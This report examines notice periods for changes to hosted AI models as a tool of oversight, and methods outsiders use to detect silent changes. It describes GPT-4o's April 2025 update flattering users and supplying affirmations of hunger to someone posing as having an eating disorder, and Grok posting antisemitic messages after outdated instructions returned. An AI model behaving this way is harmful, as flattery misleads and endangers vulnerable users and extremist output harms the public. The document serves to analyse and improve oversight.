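# Notice periods for AI model changes and retirements as a means of oversight

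## What a notice period is and what it must do to serve oversight

A notice period for an AI model is the time between a provider telling someone that it will change or withdraw the model and doing so. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. A provider can therefore change a model for all its users at once, and providers often do. Hospitals, government offices, software firms and ordinary people depend on models they have no copy of. Some get six months' warning of a change, while others get none and find out when the answers start to differ.

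Notice matters for oversight because a change can make a model worse. If people outside the company hear about the change early enough and learn the right things, they may find any fault before it reaches the public. Each change or withdrawal therefore raises four questions: who heard about it, how far in advance, what they learned, and whether they could test and act in time.

### How a model changes while its name stays the same

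A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The provider keeps them on its servers. Software developers use the model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text and the name of a model and receive an answer. Most individuals use a finished product such as ChatGPT through a chat window instead.

The weights do not produce the answer alone in either case. A router may pick which model handles a request. A system prompt, which users do not normally see, places standing instructions ahead of their text. Safety filters screen the traffic, and a setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Together these make up the system layer, and the provider can change any part of it without changing the weights.

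In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting services disclose about model changes. The weights can change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision). The system layer can change through prompts, filters, routing, tools and several other parts. A chatbot can also behave differently from the API with the same model name. A silent update is a change that affects users but that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date.

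System-layer changes can make a product noticeably worse. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes, and the weights had stayed the same. One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another added a line to the system prompt asking for less wordy answers, which hurt the quality of the code until Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic admitted that it had trouble at first telling the complaints from normal variation, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. Outsiders who did not know that anything had changed would have found the problem even harder to identify.

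The names that developers use give only partial protection. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the alias deepseek-chat in service since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. Users can't reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by how the name looks. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot. A snapshot also fixes only the weights, and Anthropic warns on the same page that updates to its router, safety classifiers and sampling occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier.

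Routers further weaken the link between a version number and the models behind it. Microsoft sells a router that chooses a model from a pool for each request. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an update that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and removed four older models. Customers on the default settings received these changes without a new deployment or version number. The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis remarked that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things."

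### Words for the end of a model, and two documents

Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model that still works. Retirement is the date from which nobody can use the model. Providers do not use these terms consistently. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "sunset" and "shut down" for what Anthropic calls retirement. Microsoft's documentation uses "Deprecated" for a model that still works but is closed to new customers, while a field in its API uses the same word for a model that no longer answers. A customer whose software checks that field could easily conclude that a retired model still works.

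Two kinds of document accompany these events. A changelog is a provider's public, dated list of changes, usually published when they take effect or afterwards. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published tests, though readers tend to assume it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without linking either to a dated snapshot.

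### Four things that people call notice

Early access lets a small group of testers, made up of government institutes, contracted specialists and sometimes a few customers, look for faults before release, while the developer can still fix or delay the model. The United States' 30-day window for government testing is an example. The public usually hears nothing at the time.

Companies mainly warn paying API customers of model changes, and usually only shortly beforehand. Microsoft notifies Azure cloud customers at least two weeks before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default. Google emails customers two weeks before it moves its "latest" alias to a new model. Chat users often get no such warning. They got none before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users and which OpenAI withdrew within days.

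Companies give longer and more formal warning of retirements. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Both companies email customers who are actively using the model. The warning gives the date the old model stops and usually names a replacement, but customers have to find out for themselves how the replacement behaves in their own work.

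Anyone can look up a record published after a change. In a *Model Release Notes* entry dated February 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that on January 10 it had reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning in ChatGPT. The company had meant to reduce the time for two settings but accidentally reduced it for a third as well, which it restored 25 days later. The entry helps a user explain a bad answer from January, but only after the user has relied on that answer. A record can still prompt useful work. When OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models, it used its *Changelog* to advise customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

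### How long is long enough

A recipient of notice has to do four things before the change takes effect: get access to the new version, test it, interpret the results, and act on them. The notice is long enough only if

notice period ≥ time to get access + time to test + time to interpret + time to act.

A well-prepared recipient may need a little less time than the sum, because it can run some stages at the same time, for instance by writing the tests before access opens. A recipient will need more time if it doesn't read the email on the day it arrives or if its first fix fails.

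To serve oversight, a notice period must give the recipient enough time, useful information, access to the new version, and some power to respond. A provider can give long notice while withholding any of the last three.

Long notice periods most often leave little time for testing because customers get access to the replacement model late. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, but names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date. Its reason is that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. Customers can then test the replacement for about 90 days on the global service, but for only about 30 days on reserved capacity in their own region. A customer whose data may not leave the region therefore has about one month of the 18 to test the replacement.

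A small omission from the content of a notice can stall a migration, as a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, shows. OpenAI had announced the shutdown of the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and the customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working and, if so, which model it would point to. Another user replied that the notice was clear enough. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date, so moving from the snapshot to the alias would have gained a customer no time.

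The power to respond can be a simple setting, such as the one that lets Azure customers refuse automatic upgrades or postpone them until the old version expires. For an external tester, it may mean access to someone who can hold back a release. Without this power, the other conditions only help people understand a change they cannot affect.

### A clinic with 14 days

In a hypothetical clinic, patients type their symptoms into a triage assistant, which directs them to emergency care, a same-day appointment or a routine one. The assistant runs on a hosted model that the clinic reaches through an alias. On day 0, the provider emails the clinic to say that the alias will point to a new snapshot on day 14. Google also gives two weeks' notice of such changes, and Microsoft gives at least two weeks.

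The clinic has 400 past cases with known outcomes, more than many small organisations would have, and 120 of them were emergencies. The time it needs, in days, is as follows.

| Stage | What the clinic does | Days needed | Finished, if the new version opens on day 0 | Finished, if the new version opens on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sets up a second deployment and clears it for patient data | 3 | Day 3 | Day 17 |
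| Test | Runs the 400 cases through the new version; nurses read the unclear answers | 5 | Day 8 | Day 22 |
| Interpret | Two doctors decide which differences matter | 4 | Day 12 | Day 26 |
| Act | Rewrites the instructions, reruns the emergencies, gets sign-off, briefs staff | 6 | Day 18 | Day 32 |

Suppose the old version sent 108 of the 120 emergencies to emergency care and the new one sends 90, so the rate falls from 90% to 75%. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) counts a change in how often a system does a given thing as a behavioural shift only if the change exceeds a threshold that suits the use. The paper's example is a hypothetical medical assistant with a threshold of 10 percentage points. Its rate of correct advice to seek urgent help rises from 85% to 90% after one update, which is within the threshold, then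 drops to 20% after the next, which exceeds it. The clinic's fall of 15 points exceeds it too, but would take many more cases to tell apart from chance than a fall to 20%, which would show up within the first couple of dozen emergencies.

The work takes 18 days and the clinic has 14. The same notice email can lead to different failures, depending on when the clinic gets access to the new version. If it gets access on day 0, action is the first stage to fail. The doctors reach their verdict on day 12, but the fix will not be ready until day 18, so for four days the clinic must either run a tool it knows is worse or switch it off and go back to the telephone. If the clinic gets access only on day 14, access fails first, and patients spend 18 days with a model that the clinic has not finished checking and correcting.

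An overlap period, in which the old and new versions are both available, changes this. Suppose the provider opens the new version on day 0 and keeps the old snapshot running until day 44, 30 days after the alias moves. Before day 14, the clinic makes a small edit to its software so that it calls the old snapshot by name, and it keeps running on that version. It finishes on day 18, 26 days before the old snapshot shuts down. If the first rewrite fails, there is still time for a second attempt, which takes six more days. Another month of warning without access to the new version would not have helped, because the clinic could not have begun testing.

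Azure's terms for changing a default version come fairly close to the arrangement, because customers can test a new version on release and switch back to the previous major version until it retires. The terms for retirement are stricter, since Microsoft grants no extensions. An overlap between snapshots also doesn't protect the clinic from a new safety filter or router unless the provider keeps the old system layer running too.

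### Overseers and dependent users

The clinic is a dependent user, a person or organisation whose work or wellbeing relies on a particular model's behaviour. It checks whether a change harms its own use. An external overseer is a regulator, government institute, auditor or independent researcher who examines the model from outside the company for danger to the public. The overseer might check whether the new version gives more help to someone building a weapon or attacking a network, or whether it encourages delusions in people who are unwell. Neither can do the other's checking, because a government institute will not test the new version on the clinic's 120 emergencies and the clinic cannot test for help with weapons.

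They therefore need different notices. An overseer needs notice before release, because a dangerous capability can do harm on the first day. The notice can be confidential, but it has to identify the exact snapshot and the safeguards around it, or the findings can't be tied to what the public receives. That link is currently missing for chat products. Of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

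Users who depend on a model can manage with notice given at or after release, as long as the old version keeps running. They benefit most from knowing which model names the change affects, where each alias will point, what behavior changes the provider already knows about, and until what date both versions will work.

Some people are in neither group of recipients. Providers write to account holders, so the clinic's patients hear of the change only if the clinic tells them. Independent researchers may have no active deployment, in which case they get no email, even though Anthropic lists researchers' loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

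The interests of the two audiences can also conflict. If an overseer finds that the old version is dangerous, the overlap that protects the clinic prolongs the danger. Providers reserve the right to move faster in such cases: OpenAI shortens its notice periods where safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement. In June 2025 OpenAI began rolling back a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Sixty days' notice would have been unreasonable in that case because it would have kept the snapshot in use.

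A quick rollback to the earlier version can substitute for notice when the provider's own monitoring detects the harm. That monitoring would miss the clinic's misdirected emergencies, because an answer that sends a patient to a routine appointment would not trigger a content filter, and only the clinic finds out what happened to the patient.

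## Behaviour changes that arrived without warning: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude in 2025

A provider can only give notice of what it knows about a change. In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each made changes that left a chatbot worse, and each later published an account of what had gone wrong. None warned users of the fault because, by their own accounts, none knew about it. The value of a notice period depends largely on how much the provider knows about the change itself, and the three companies differed in this.

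### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, when 500 million people used the product each week. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, describes how the company makes such an update. Engineers train a base model on examples of ideal answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals score correctness or safety, and others score whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

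The April update combined several changes that OpenAI meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

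A toy example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a weight *w* and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are

candid = 0.8 − 0.3*w*, flattering = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves it ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size takes *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested each change separately, starting from *w* = 0, would have seen the candid answer stay ahead both times.

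The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over being honest or serving their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first and shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company was researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people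 who tried it seemed to like it.

The only warning came from employees who talk to each new model before launch. Some reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

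The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive called the chatbot "too sycophant-y" less than 48 hours after announcing the update. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for about three days before the first fix, and some had it for nearly five.

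### Whether notice would have caught the flattery

OpenAI described the update in its *Model Release Notes* on April 25. It wrote that GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Even if OpenAI had sent out this text two weeks earlier, nobody could have predicted from it that the model would flatter them. The company later admitted that the notes had contained too little information, and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

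Describing a change in behaviour is difficult even for a willing provider. In an August 2024 entry about an earlier GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating this was still a research problem.

Even without knowing about the fault, OpenAI could have disclosed more in April 2025. It knew that it had added a reward signal based on users' ratings and that some of its testers were uneasy. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A notice containing those facts would have given researchers a good idea of what to test for.

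They would also have needed access to the new version. OpenAI released its March 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in the API, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, on the same day, so developers could first examine it at release. The April entry did not mention the API.

The test could have been simple. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg's reporting in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. A researcher could have given a few dozen similar requests to the old and new versions and compared the answers. This would probably have revealed the problem, since ordinary users noticed the flattery within a weekend. But there were hundreds of millions of users, and a small group of testers might have missed it.

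Early access alone would not have been enough, because the people in OpenAI's A/B test had early access. Their ratings favoured the update because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. An early-access programme that collected the same ratings from volunteers would have repeated the mistake. Outside testers would have had to look for harm deliberately, as the user who pretended to have an eating disorder did.

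They would also have needed some way to delay the launch. OpenAI's own testers had access to the model and correctly suspected a problem, but the company overruled them. Outsiders who were free to publish their results would have been harder to overrule. One or two weeks of access would probably have been enough for a fault this conspicuous, because testing and interpretation would have taken days and OpenAI would only have had to hold back the update.

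### What OpenAI promised afterwards, and its record since

OpenAI made a number of promises in the two post-mortems. Its release notes from May 2025 to November 2026 allow a partial check.

| Promise | Record in the release notes |
|---|---|
| Communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones | Mostly kept, with an entry on the day of the change; several entries are late or missing |
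| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Limitations sections in two entries in June 2025, and none since |
| In some cases, add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch | No entry offers one for a change to an existing model's behaviour |
| Test for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a launch | The notes do not cover internal launch decisions |

OpenAI began well, publishing an entry on May 12, 2025 about a minor edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that helped the model call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. It has since announced many changes to tone, including a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, made through the system prompt.

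The gaps began within five weeks of the promise. OpenAI published no entry when it deployed a new o4-mini snapshot, and first mentioned it in the notes when rolling it back in June 2025. OpenAI broke the promise more clearly in January 2026, when it cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time and took 25 days to disclose even the intentional reductions.

OpenAI also announces changes in different places, so a user who relied only on its *Model Release Notes* page would have missed several in 2026. On August 6, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the model would be more reliable with facts and give more focused answers for paying users, and that free users were getting a new default model. *Model Release Notes* has no entry for either change, or for the second adjustment to GPT-5.5 Instant, which 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details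 here* covered in mid-2026.

On October 29, 2026, eighteen months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter answers and "reduce overly flattering language", according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who had not signed in, as well as to the model that Plus and Pro subscribers get after reaching their message limits. OpenAI did not list the change in its separate *ChatGPT release notes*, where the only item for that day concerned usage allowances. The model update entry also gave no figures for how often GPT-6 had flattered people before the update or would do so afterwards, so outsiders who wanted to know whether the fix worked would have had to measure it without OpenAI's help.

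Nearly all of these announcements came on the day of the change. A rare exception was the launch of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, which reached free users one day after the announcement because paying users got it first. OpenAI had promised to communicate proactively but had not promised any lead time, so a same-day announcement keeps the promise but leaves nobody time to test. The company gives much more notice of retirements. On May 28, 2026, it gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire the o3 model, and on the same day it began changing the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers without notice.

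Of the two entries that mentioned limitations, the June 7, 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode came closest to what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI warned users that the update could cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch, and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. The other entry, three days later, mainly listed features that the new o3-pro model did not support.

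There is little sign of the alpha phase that OpenAI promised. In October 2026 it gave administrators at large organisations a two-week preview of GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model that stayed off unless they enabled it. The preview was useful early access, but to a new specialist model rather than a changed version of one that people already use. TestingCatalog once spotted a list of "Alpha models" inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI apparently released by accident and quickly withdrew. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so the absence of a public programme doesn't prove that it broke its promise.

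### Grok's outdated instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users' posts on the social network X. According to Maginative (2025), Musk announced on July 4, 2025, that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would "notice a difference". Users could not have tested anything based on this announcement.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated a piece of code that affects what the Grok bot on X receives. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update unexpectedly brought in outdated instructions. According to The Decoder, these told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements or blindly follow mainstream opinion or the media, and they led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it answered, even extremist ones. Grok published antisemitic messages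 and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, though people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company then removed the code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

On this account, xAI knew that it was changing the code but not that the change would alter Grok's instructions. A notice written by an employee would have described the intended change and left out the harmful part. But the harmful part was in plain English, unlike OpenAI's fault, which lay in model weights that nobody can read. If xAI's software had automatically published the full text Grok would receive a day before the change took effect, an outsider could have spotted the old instructions that the company had missed.

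Reading the instructions might not have been enough to predict how Grok would behave. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much bad material was coming from the underlying model. If so, the same instructions could be fairly harmless in one model and dangerous in another, and an outsider would have had to run the new version to find out.

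### Faults in the servers behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults in how Anthropic runs its models made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the faults to engineering work on the company's servers. Anthropic had not changed the models and did not intend to change their behaviour.

The longest-lasting fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its machines made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Someone whose first message went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users were affected more than others.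 About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share never exceeded 0.18% among customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud, and it stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, so an outsider testing the model through either service would have found almost no sign of the fault.

A second fault, on August 25, came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third came from an attempt to improve how the system picks each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the system chooses among the likeliest. The new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The system sometimes dropped the likeliest candidate, so the same prompt could work once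 and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic took weeks to understand what was happening. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent work on its servers. On September 9, it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two faults, though its post-mortem eight days later described three. The announcement thanked users whose detailed reports had helped.

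Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on its public systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who thought this was the wrong emphasis and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that each piece of code does what it should.

Anthropic could have announced the traffic change of August 29 in advance, but it had no reason to think that customers would care, and customers warned about every such adjustment would soon stop reading the warnings. A dated public record of such changes would have been more useful, because anyone comparing it with the surge in complaints would have seen a possible cause the same day.

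### What the companies knew beforehand

The three episodes suggest that behaviour changes can be sorted by what the provider means to do and what it expects to happen. A change is intended if the provider knows what it is changing and roughly how behaviour will differ. It is unforeseen if the provider means to change behaviour but does not expect the harm, as with GPT-4o. It is accidental if the provider does not mean to change behaviour in that way, as with the Claude servers and, on xAI's account, Grok's old instructions.

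All three kinds occurred in the Claude Code episode of spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them in enough detail to compare them with the 2025 cases.

| Change | Kind | What the provider expected | Time until a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower default reasoning effort (March 2026) | Intended | Slightly less intelligence, much shorter waits | 34 days |
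| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Unforeseen | A better personality; some testers had doubts | About 3 days to the first fix, 5 to full rollback |
| Claude Code, instruction to write less (April 2026) | Unforeseen | Shorter answers with no loss of quality | 4 days |
| Grok's outdated instructions (July 2025) | Accidental | An ordinary code update | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning (March 2026) | Accidental | A single clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | 15 days |
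| Claude routing fault (August 2025) | Accidental | No change in behaviour | 30 days |

Advance notice works best for intended changes, because the provider can describe the effect and users can prepare. Even then, the default setting matters a lot. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, it explained the change in a message inside the tool and let users raise the effort again. Most users kept the new default, many complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic eventually restored the old setting.

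For unforeseen changes, notice helps only if it comes with access to the new version and outsiders run tests that the provider did not. Such notice is more likely to expose a large fault than a small one. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and saw no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Outsiders would have needed many more trials to detect that drop than to notice a chatbot praising hunger.

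Developers can't give notice of most accidental changes, though in cases such as Grok's, software could have published the altered text. The bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, so Anthropic had nothing to announce. Developers have to handle such faults through monitoring and rollback, and how fast they can do so depends on how soon someone notices the problem. xAI disabled the Grok bot within a day because its messages were public and obviously offensive. The routing fault, which at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, lasted a month.

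Providers can limit the damage by releasing changes slowly. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less intelligent. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. A slow release exposes fewer people to faults that nobody could have announced, and it keeps the old version running for comparison. The provider must also measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release too, but it did not detect the flattery because it measured how much people liked the answers.

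## Detecting a change from outside: how many queries and how much time it takes

Anthropic needed weeks to trace its 2025 server faults, even with full access to its own servers. Outsiders see only a model's answers, but they can send the same questions before and after a suspected change and test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Researchers have developed tests of this kind that can run every hour for about $2 a year per model. A positive result shows only that something has changed. Showing that the model has become more harmful takes many more queries, a lot of human work and, usually, access to both the old and new versions.

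### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the best-known early comparison. They gave eight sets of tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI then offered through its API. In one task, the models had to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, barely better than guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also wrote programs for 50 easy coding problems, and the share that worked without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

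The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on primes, and its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 2.4%, as Gizmodo reported. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique now on the website AI as Normal Technology, explained that the March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. The March version therefore scored well because every number in the test was prime. According to the critique, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the paper didn't show a loss of capability, because a model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt.

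The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the paper, which added the composite numbers. GPT-4 still did much better in March, but mostly because it worked through the steps. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

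The June version produced less working code because it put extra formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March version's programs worked, compared with 70% of the June version's. The change therefore broke the products of developers whose software ran the answers directly, but improved the products of those whose software stripped out the marks.

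On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Between 3% and 7% of the answers changed when the same version was run twice. Any test for a change has to allow for this variation.

### How to tell that something changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of answers differ by more than random variation would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs nothing but text. The tester sends each prompt to both versions several times and counts, for every pair of answers to the same prompt, the share of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test then combines three averages:

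distance = similarity within old answers + similarity within new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new.

Suppose two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new ones at 32%, and an old and a new one at only 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could produce 0.12, the tester pools the old and new answers, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a distance of 0.12 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed, which limits false alarms to 5%.

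With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of Meta's Llama models as served by a particular company. At a stricter false-alarm level of 1%, 11 of the 31 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

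Other researchers have adapted the idea. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that compares one answer from the endpoint with about 100 from the tester's own copy of the model, so the test doesn't work for closed models such as Claude. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to an agent's choice of tools (an agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software). This suits products in which a harmful change would show up more in actions than in wording.

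#### Log probabilities

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper test that uses them. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for a single token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. After ten repetitions with each version, the tester averages the values for each candidate and measures the difference between the two sets of averages. The values fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so the tester again shuffles the results to check whether chance could explain the difference.

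To measure how small a change the test could detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies were trained further on between one and 512 examples, some had part of their weights deleted, and the rest had random noise added to their weights. Across five small open models, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered copy than to the unaltered original, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

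The researchers then queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a strict threshold for an alarm, 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were real without confirmation. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two didn't reply.

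The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could contact through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, did so. Providers can make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. The test needs only one token of output, but in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

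#### Near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got almost the same sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's top choice. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice. In an exact tie, the model picks each token half the time. Suppose an update then moves the scores apart by just 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 50.2% of the time, which no tester would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it does so 99.995% of the time.

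To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference and later sends each prompt three more times. A single prompt would be unreliable, because a model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of tests, which would look like a change.

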